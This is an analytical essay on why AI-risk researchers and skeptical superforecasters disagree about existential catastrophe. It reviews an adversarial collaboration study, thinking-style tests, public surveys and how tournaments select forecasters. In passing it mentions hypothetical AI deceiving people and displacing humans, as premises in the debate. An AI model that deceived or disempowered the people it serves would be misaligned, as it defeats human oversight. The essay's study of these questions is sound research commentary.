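In July 2023, Alexander complained that many of the tournament's forecasters had never really encountered the case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a second study that could test this complaint. In April and May, it had asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to work out why they disagreed. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

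The skeptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned group also had 11 members, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

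The skeptics began with background reading on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. Participants also argued on an online forum. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

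### Eight weeks of argument

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%, close to the concerned group's lowest of 2.4%. The skeptics also differed widely among themselves, with the lowest final forecast at one in a million.

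Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. So four people in the group that supposedly prefers theory changed their forecasts because of society's response or a base rate.

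Small changes like these are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects about whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the 22 forecasters had little new evidence beyond each other's arguments and the news.

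Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: the groups hadn't understood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters more basic than AI.

They found little evidence that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said. The concerned group knew, for instance, that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. In their summary, the researchers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence.

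The evidence that the two groups understood each other's arguments seems moderate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also told the researchers that the other group had misunderstood them. But the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and had certainly encountered the argument for AI risk by the end.

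Different predictions about the near future didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about events by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. If the groups had disagreed only about what would happen by 2030, their second estimates should have matched. But if there were a year-long war between major powers, for example, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 40% and the skeptical group's was 0.20%.

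Answering even the best question, about dangerous capabilities, would have removed only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Participants didn't say how they would respond if several surprising events happened together, so a combination might narrow the gap more.

### A disagreement about timing

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that is better than people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. People who simply distrusted speculative claims about technology would be unlikely to give such a high probability.

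The researchers also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The table shows when each group expected the harm.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
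|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The skeptics' figures add up to nearly 40% rather than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected this century to be decisive, while the skeptics thought the danger would continue for centuries. The groups also differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, though three skeptics said it would never happen.

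The skeptics expected such a long delay after the arrival of powerful AI because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, and that machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much. The concerned group put this chance at 4%.

The similar totals of 40% and 30% also depend on counting many kinds of harm together. When the researchers asked only about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

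Even for the death of more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the concerned group's median probability was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places. Many skeptics still found their own estimates alarming. One thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

These answers suggest that believing the world changes slowly is separate from believing that theories about the future usually fail. No demonstration or historical record could justify a confident forecast for the year 3023, so the skeptics had to rely on some theory of what AI will eventually do to arrive at 30%. A belief in slow change explains their forecast well because it lowers the risk for this century but leaves plenty of time for harm afterward.

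The forecasts of economic growth support the same explanation. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. But members of each group disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Six members of the concerned group thought it would be a good sign, because people would have had to keep very powerful AI under control, and the other five thought it would be a bad sign. Among the skeptics, five thought it would be a bad sign, two thought it would be a good sign, and four saw no connection.

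### How each group argued

Rosenberg and colleagues thought that many of the disagreements came from beliefs that weren't specific to AI. The skeptics seemed more inclined to think that the world is too complicated to follow anyone's theory and that a long chain of specific events rarely happens. They also expected new technology to take a long time to develop and spread. Three of them named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. One skeptic, whom the researchers refer to as Blake, said during a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory is based on something like mathematics.

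The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and tended to think that AI would change the world so much that past cases were a poor guide. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

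The concerned group, however, started partly from a reference class, the species that humans had driven to extinction. The skeptics also offered theories. One skeptic argued that an AI system that deceived people would perform worse than an honest one because it would have to spend resources on deception. Others argued that violence is risky for whoever starts it, or that systems trained on human data would absorb human values. These are premises about how AI works, and when the skeptics wrote, nobody had tested them on anything like a superintelligent system.

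Some of the concerned also denied that their argument was long. Wesley, another pseudonym, said the argument was roughly that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley didn't think this was convoluted. So a skeptic who says that long arguments usually fail and a concerned person who trusts this one may disagree about how many steps it has, rather than about how far to trust a long argument.

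The two groups also disagreed about individual premises. Gus, one of the skeptics, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. Members of the concerned group thought most goals an advanced system might have would give it a reason to take resources people need.

### What news would change their minds?

The 37 questions show what kinds of news each group would have found persuasive. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked them by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast.

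Riley, a member of the concerned group, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 30%. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates. Riley thought there was a 20% chance of this and would then drop to 15%. If it didn't happen, Riley's forecast would have to rise to 33.75%, because the two possible forecasts must average out to the current one:

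20% × 15% + 80% × 33.75% = 30%

The expected change in Riley's forecast is therefore always zero, so a useful measure has to count moves in both directions. The researchers used this formula for the value of moving from an old forecast to a new one:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

D is the improvement Riley should expect from using the new forecast, under a scoring rule that rewards people for having given a high probability to whatever happens. The value of the question is the average of the two possible improvements:

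20% × D(15%, 30%) + 80% × D(33.75%, 30%) ≈ 0.0064

This calculation uses base-10 logarithms. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth about 0.265 to Riley, so the news about alignment researchers is worth about 2.4% of the maximum. Riley was the median member of the concerned group on this question, so the group's median value was 2.43%. This question was the group's most valuable one about events by 2030.

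Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all if alignment researchers had halved their estimates. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't convince Gus now, a change in their views wasn't necessarily a reason to follow them. Finding out whether the researchers halved their estimates was also likely to widen the gap between the groups. Most participants thought the researchers probably wouldn't, and in that case people like Riley would become slightly more worried while most skeptics kept the same forecasts.

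The table compares this question with five others, with each value given as a percentage of the maximum. The concerned group started at a median of 25% and the skeptical group at 0.10%.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned forecast | Value to the concerned | Skeptical forecast | Value to the skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 2.43% | 0.10% | 0% |
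| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 40% | 2.04% | 0.20% | 0% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 0.67% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 0.43% | 1.0% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 25% | 0% | 0.75% | 0.45% |

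The theoretical solution to alignment produced the most striking contrast, since it would reduce the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the median skeptical forecast unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues saw this as an example of the concerned group giving more weight to theory and to alignment experts. The skeptics' estimates still had room to fall, because a collapse in investment would have halved them.

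But the skeptics had other reasons to ignore such a solution. Under the question's terms, a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether researchers had found one, so a skeptic might have doubted the judges. Many skeptics already expected people to be able to align or control AI, or thought extinction unlikely mainly because killing everyone is hard. For them, even a correct solution on paper would make little difference.

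The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that skeptics wait for something they can observe. The skeptics' two most valuable questions by 2030 were both about what superforecasters would predict. A superforecaster's prediction about the year 2100 is no more a demonstration than an alignment researcher's theory. The skeptics may therefore have distrusted particular people more than theory.

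The concerned group similarly favored its own side, but gave superforecasters' opinions at least a little weight. The researchers thought participants weren't simply planning to copy their peers, because if people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too.

The skeptics also weren't harder to move, relative to how little uncertainty they had. The researchers found each person's most valuable question and compared its value with the oracle's, which is the maximum. The median was about 5% of that maximum for the concerned and nearly 10% for the skeptics. For a skeptic who starts at 1%, a question worth that much might have a 20% chance of raising the forecast to 3.4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4%. Both medians are probably too high, though, because they come from choosing the best of 37 rough answers.

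All six answers in the table came from forecasts that participants made in about ten minutes. To test how much this mattered, the researchers asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI in both a ten-minute and a one-hour version. The disasters would have raised the median concerned forecast to 37% in the ten-minute version but lowered it to 17% in the one-hour version. The skeptics' answer rose from 0.32% to 1.3% with the longer version. The questions about alignment researchers and a theoretical solution stayed near the top of the concerned group's ranking after the researchers allowed for chance, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

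### Is it a difference in reasoning?

The 2023 study supports the claim that the two groups argued differently about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they reason differently in general or that their reasoning led them to their forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues described their findings about worldviews as observations and said that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. They didn't report using coders who were unaware of the participants' forecasts. They illustrated each group's beliefs with quotations, but some of those given for the skeptics came from members of the concerned group whom the researchers had asked for the skeptics' best arguments. These quotations show that the concerned group could describe a distrust of theory, but not how many skeptics felt it.

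With 11 people in each group, even a careful count might not have shown whether the groups reasoned differently. Suppose coders had found that eight of the concerned and three of the skeptics relied mainly on theory. If the groups didn't really differ, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

The organizers also chose participants for their views on AI risk and left out anyone in the middle. People may have given the kinds of reasons they did because they had to defend those views, rather than because they usually reason that way. A fairer test would recruit people regardless of their views on AI.

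The researchers argued that if the groups had disagreed only about facts, learning a new fact should have brought them together. They took the groups' distrust of each other's judgment as evidence of a deeper disagreement. But that distrust could be specific to AI. A skeptic might think that alignment researchers have spent too long talking to one another, but accept a long theoretical argument about trade from an economist.

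The groups also came from different communities. The organizers found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, the wider effective altruism movement and AI research organizations, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. Each community may have taught its members both a way of arguing and a view of AI.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that academic philosophers may learn not to put much faith in argument, because they constantly meet arguments with plausible premises that fail to convince their colleagues. Readers of LessWrong also take arguments seriously, but they have reached a consensus on some large questions, which may make them more optimistic about what argument can achieve. The commenter admitted that this consensus might simply come from attracting similar people. Gus's experience fits the suggestion about philosophers. Discussing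 thought experiments at college had made Gus highly skeptical of them, and Gus put instrumental convergence in the same category.

The two groups may also differ in personality. The researchers suspected that the skeptics were more conscientious, because they spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails. But this evidence comes from one project, and the concerned group may just have been busier. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience.

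## Do tests of thinking style predict concern about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's researchers used what the concerned and skeptical groups wrote and said about AI to judge how each group reasoned. A psychological test would be a cleaner measure because people can take one without thinking about AI. But published correlations between such tests and belief in an AI catastrophe are hard to find, and the common tests don't measure how much someone trusts a long argument that conflicts with a base rate.

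### Three common measures

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), scores help predict how well people do on other reasoning and decision tasks, even after researchers control for intelligence.

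Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that may include items such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me." *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which students who scored high were more sensitive to the quality of the arguments in a text, such as one favoring higher tuition fees.

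Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own views and revise them in response. A typical test item is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that high scorers tend to be less superstitious, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.53 in some of their online samples. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means knowing one score doesn't help predict the other.) The correlations with belief in conspiracy theories were weaker, between −0.19 and −0.29.

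These tests overlap, but they measure partly different traits. Someone can enjoy hard thinking and still refuse to give up a favorite belief. Psychologists have also found that trusting one's intuition and seeing truth in black and white are partly separate from both enjoyment of thinking and willingness to change one's mind.

We can't tell from this whether a high scorer will fear AI. The bat-and-ball question has a known answer, so researchers know which response is the tempting mistake. With AI, people disagree about which view is the mistake. A worried person may think it is assuming that computers only do what people program them to do, while an unworried person may think it is believing a vivid story about machines taking over.

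The actively open-minded thinking scale has a similar problem. Stanovich and Toplak list studies in which high scorers were better at evaluating arguments, and others in which they were better at using base rates. Since the scale predicts both skills, it can't show which one a person will rely on when the two conflict. The word "evidence" is also ambiguous, because someone unmoved by arguments for AI risk can agree that beliefs should follow the evidence and still not count an argument about future machines as evidence.

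*Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* notes that people with philosophical training tend to score higher on reflective reasoning. But Carlsmith and Thorstad, both philosophers, disagree enormously about the same six premises.

### The nearest studies

In the ideal study, people would take one of these tests and estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The study would also record their education and how much they already knew about the argument. Several studies include some of these parts.

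*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) comes close to testing whether thinking style predicts belief in existential risk from AI. It asked 1,850 people about their need for cognition and about whether unchecked AI development could be an existential danger. But it combined the second question with four others, on subjects such as job losses and voter manipulation, into a general scale of perceived AI risk. Someone who fears unemployment could score high without expecting AI to kill anyone.

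Other surveys asked about catastrophe but compared the answers with factors other than thinking style. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a June 2023 survey of 402 American adults by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world." Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, while people more familiar with technology had more favorable ones. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that 664 students were split in their estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI. Students with high and low estimates differed in socioeconomic status, but the estimates weren't related to gender or department. A study of thinking style would therefore need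 to account for temperament and social background as well as education.

Researchers have found one link between cognitive reflection and views of extinction, but it concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* examined whether people think extinction would be much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, and the British Psychological Society reports that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were more likely to think so. A person could hold that view and still put the risk from AI near zero. For ordinary health threats, *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats* found that neither cognitive reflection nor need for cognition was associated with people's deliberate judgments of their own risk.

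In the widest survey of beliefs and open-mindedness, *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (2020), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues gave an eight-item open-mindedness questionnaire to 1,692 people across three studies. High scorers were less likely to believe in extrasensory perception, conspiracies or God, and more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet. This suggests that high scorers should worry more about AI catastrophe if people think of it as a scientific warning, like climate change, and less if people think of it as a prophecy.

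High scorers also tended to be politically liberal, and the questionnaire predicted beliefs better among Democrats than among Republicans. A correlation between scores and fear of AI could therefore be due to politics.

The wording of the questionnaire also matters. Stanovich and Toplak were startled that other researchers reported correlations of −0.50 to −0.70 between open-mindedness and religiosity, because they had usually found −0.25 to −0.40 in their own studies. The other researchers had used short questionnaires with a larger share of items about revising "beliefs." Stanovich and Toplak suspect that religious people think of God when they read that word, while secular people think of something easier to give up, such as an opinion about which supermarket has the better deli counter. Similarly, someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years might think of a belief that is harder to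 give up than someone who has never thought about the subject would.

In the general public, fear of AI may have little to do with the argument about power-seeking. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults in which nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near judged global threats to be more severe, even after the researchers allowed for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Each participant read about only one of five kinds of threat, and AI was an example of one kind, so the survey provides little evidence about AI specifically. But it shows how a weak overall correlation between open-mindedness and concern about AI could mislead, because two opposite tendencies could cancel out. Open-minded people might be more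 worried than others if they had studied the argument, and less worried if they hadn't, because fewer of them expect the end of the world for religious reasons.

In an experiment reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people reasoned. They randomly assigned some of 568 Americans to 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. The training taught that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if enough is at stake, a common argument for working to prevent extinction. It didn't make people give preventing extinction a higher priority. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5% in the trained group and 12% in the untrained group.

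This is some evidence that practice in explicit reasoning doesn't automatically make people more worried. But the question covered extinction from any cause, and the untrained group's 12% may have been unusually high, since the median in two of the team's other American surveys was 5%. The participants also practiced estimating probabilities, which might have lowered their estimates whether or not they came to trust arguments more.

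### Why people reject the warning

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed and why, and reported the results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations of those who disagreed into themes, and some people mentioned more than one.

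Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Another 23.4% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups said that people would control AI (8.8%), that AI wasn't capable of such harm (5%), or that the fear came from science fiction (2.9%).

Distrust of long arguments wasn't among these themes. The most common reason is about priorities rather than probability, since someone could put the risk at 5% and still think climate change should come first. Many of the other reasons are short arguments about AI, for example that it will always depend on humans. A few people appealed to experience. One noted that 39 years had passed since they wrote a research paper, in 1984, about how AI would destroy humanity.

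Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated the weakness of current AI as enough reason not to worry now. Their answers resemble the unmoved reader's, but don't show that they had followed the argument for AI risk and then declined to trust it. They may also have been relying on unstated premises, such as that there would be time to respond once AI became dangerous.

People who campaign about AI risk suggest that the public is hard to reach because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give these explanations in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The test shows which messages worked better, but not whether any of these explanations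 is right.

### What one evening of argument changed

A survey at Harvard measured how far hearing the case for AI risk moved people's estimates, which is closer to measuring trust in argument. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of extinction from AI. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

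Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The table shows the change by how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
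|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The correlation between familiarity and the change was −0.38. A simple explanation, unrelated to reasoning style, is that people who already knew the argument had taken it into account before they arrived, so hearing it again gave them little reason to change their views. A researcher who used the size of the change to measure trust in argument, without asking about familiarity, would mistake newcomers for people who are easily persuaded. Researchers could make the same mistake with experts, whose familiarity with safety concepts also varies.

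The fall among experts comes from only two people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it. If a future organizer gave the audience a thinking-style test before the talk, the results could show whether style predicts the change in estimates among people equally familiar with the subject.

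### When everyone scores high

Giving the tests to the experts and superforecasters who took part in the 2022 tournament might not explain why their forecasts differ, because the two groups may have similar average scores. Stanovich and Toplak cite a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues as connecting actively open-minded thinking with accurate forecasting. Superforecasters therefore probably score above average on this measure, though that connection doesn't show by how much. Experts with years of academic training probably score well too.

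A sample of high scorers also makes it harder to detect a real relationship, because the scores vary less. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation in the public, and *u* is the spread of scores in the narrower sample divided by the spread in the public, the correlation in the narrower sample is:

r(narrow) = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose the correlation between open-mindedness and worry about AI is 0.30 in the public. Differences in open-mindedness then account for 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in worry, and other influences account for 91%. Now suppose the spread of open-mindedness scores is half as large among forecasters. Variation depends on the square of the spread, so open-mindedness contributes a quarter as much, or 2.25%, while the other influences still contribute 91%. The total is 93.25% of the original variation, and the correlation among forecasters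 is the square root of 2.25 ÷ 93.25, or about 0.155.

In this example, open-mindedness affects worry just as much as before, but the effect is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 85 people. For a correlation of 0.155, they need more than 300. They would have about a 50% chance of detecting the smaller correlation with all 169 of the tournament's participants, and about a 10% chance with the 22 people in the 2023 study.

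The 2023 study would also have the opposite problem. Its organizers left out people with moderate views on AI, and comparing only the two extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation. With such a small sample and two opposing distortions, it would be hard to draw any conclusion from the participants' test scores.

The tests distinguish poorly between high scorers. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, only 19% of 375 participants scored at or below the midpoint for open-mindedness, so most described themselves as willing to follow the evidence. The classic cognitive reflection questions are so well known that some people remember the answers, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* calls for fresher questions. Superforecasters and LessWrong readers seem especially likely to have seen the classic bat-and-ball question before.

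### A better measure

A better test would ask people to judge actual arguments. Marin and colleagues asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 weak arguments on five controversial topics, including nuclear power and euthanasia. One was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because splitting atoms by force is unnatural. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (correlation −0.38), cognitive reflection (−0.29) or need for cognition (−0.24) gave the weak arguments lower ratings on average.

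These ratings resemble the error rate that determines how much a convincing argument should count. But people could also rate weak arguments low because they dislike arguments in general. The study included 20 strong arguments, but only as fillers.

Whether people accepted weak arguments depended more on their opinions than on their thinking style. Approval of genetically modified food had a correlation of −0.61 with accepting weak arguments against it. Actively open-minded thinking had a correlation of −0.38 with accepting those arguments, but only 0.04 with accepting weak arguments in favor of the food. Stanovich and Toplak likewise found that people who score high on open-mindedness are no better than others at avoiding bias toward their own side. A test of trust in argument therefore needs topics on which participants have no strong opinions, and arguments on both sides.

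The arguments in the Finnish study were also only a sentence or so long. To test the proposed divide, researchers would need to give the same people longer arguments, both reassuring and alarming, that conflict with base rates in subjects such as medicine, trade and engineering. For each one, participants would give three probabilities: one based only on past cases, one that assumes the argument is sound, and one that reflects their overall view. The weight they put on the argument would then be:

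weight = (overall − past cases) ÷ (if sound − past cases)

Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 10% based on past cases and at 60% if the argument is sound. One gives an overall estimate of 45%, which means she gives the argument a weight of 0.7. The other gives an overall estimate of 15%, which means he gives it a weight of 0.1. If they would return to the 10% estimate when the argument fails, the weight is also the probability they assign to the argument being sound.

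Researchers could first check whether people who put a lot of weight on an argument about medicine also do so for arguments about trade and engineering. If they don't, no general habit could explain their views on AI. If they do, researchers could then test whether the average weight people put on arguments predicts their estimates of AI risk, comparing people with similar knowledge of the subject. Since trust in argument can make an optimist more optimistic, researchers should also ask participants which argument about AI they find most persuasive.

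The arguments should be about questions whose answers the researchers know and the participants don't, so that the results can separate trust in arguments from skill at judging them. Someone who gives good arguments a weight of 0.7 and bad ones 0.1 has the same average as someone who gives every argument 0.4, but only the first person can tell good arguments from bad.

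## Does the way each group was selected explain its forecasts?

Superforecasters earned that title by doing well on a long series of questions whose answers later became known. This selection may have favored people who expect little to change. People who find the argument for AI risk convincing are also more likely to become experts on AI risk. The two groups might therefore disagree because of how their members were selected, regardless of what those members think of abstract argument in general.

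### How tournaments selected superforecasters

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran it from 2011 to 2015. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

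The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of someone who puts 75% on one of two outcomes and turns out to be right. Her score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5.

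### Does expecting no change win tournaments?

Tournament questions often ask whether something newsworthy will happen soon, and usually it doesn't. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyzed superforecasters' predictions of 123 events from the IARPA tournament, of which 23 occurred. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the answer was yes to 25 of 113 questions from a 2025 tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran to test AI systems. This seems to give an advantage to people who assume that things will mostly stay as they are.

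These figures count events that happened, which isn't quite the same as counting changes. If the question is whether a president will still be in office in June, "yes" means no change. To measure the advantage properly, someone would have to compare each answer with the situation when the question opened.

Becoming a superforecaster takes more than expecting nothing to happen, though. If 23 of 123 events occur, someone who answers 0% every time gets a Brier score of 0.37, and someone who always answers 19%, the actual average, gets 0.30. The best superforecaster in the tournament's second year scored 0.14. This comparison is rough, because the questions differed and forecasters could update their answers as news came in, but a score as low as 0.14 still requires being good at telling which events will happen.

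Defenders of superforecasters say tournaments select for calibration and frequent revision. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If they had mainly been lucky, most would have fallen back toward the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. The more accurate volunteers also revised their forecasts more. Tetlock claims commitment to revising one's beliefs and to self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo couldn't find the data behind this.

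The tournament may also have favored people who start from base rates. Tetlock's team randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, which included how to use reference classes, and the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. When trained volunteers recorded which lessons they had used for a forecast, the lesson on reference classes was the only one associated with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo warns that this may be because questions with a good reference class are easier. But if the lesson did help, selection and reasoning style aren't fully separate explanations, because tournaments may have selected such people, and starting from base rates may have led them to give low estimates of AI risk.

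Questions with an alarming base rate can show whether superforecasters trust base rates or expect calm, because trust in base rates would lead to high forecasts. Their forecasts for natural pandemics were low, which suggests an expectation of calm more than trust in base rates, but that was only one question.

### Can a tournament tell 1% from 0.1%?

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The Brier score doubles these by also counting the error on the opposite outcome, but this one question still changes the gap between their average scores over 100 questions by only 0.000002. A tenfold disagreement about risk therefore barely affects their scores. If the event does happen, they score 1.96 and 2.00 on the question, so both do terribly and the more confident one does only slightly worse.

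On average, people get the best Brier score by reporting what they believe. But superforecasters earned their title by finishing near the top, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* notes that competing for rank can remove the incentive to be honest. For example, if 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens, and in that case someone who said 0.1% every time beats someone who correctly said 1%.

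This kind of luck would not last if a tournament asked thousands of such questions. But a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organizers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Within that range, superforecasters were so impressively precise that their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest five percentage points, though Kokotajlo later learned that the correct figure might be ten. Either way, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI are less than three points apart.

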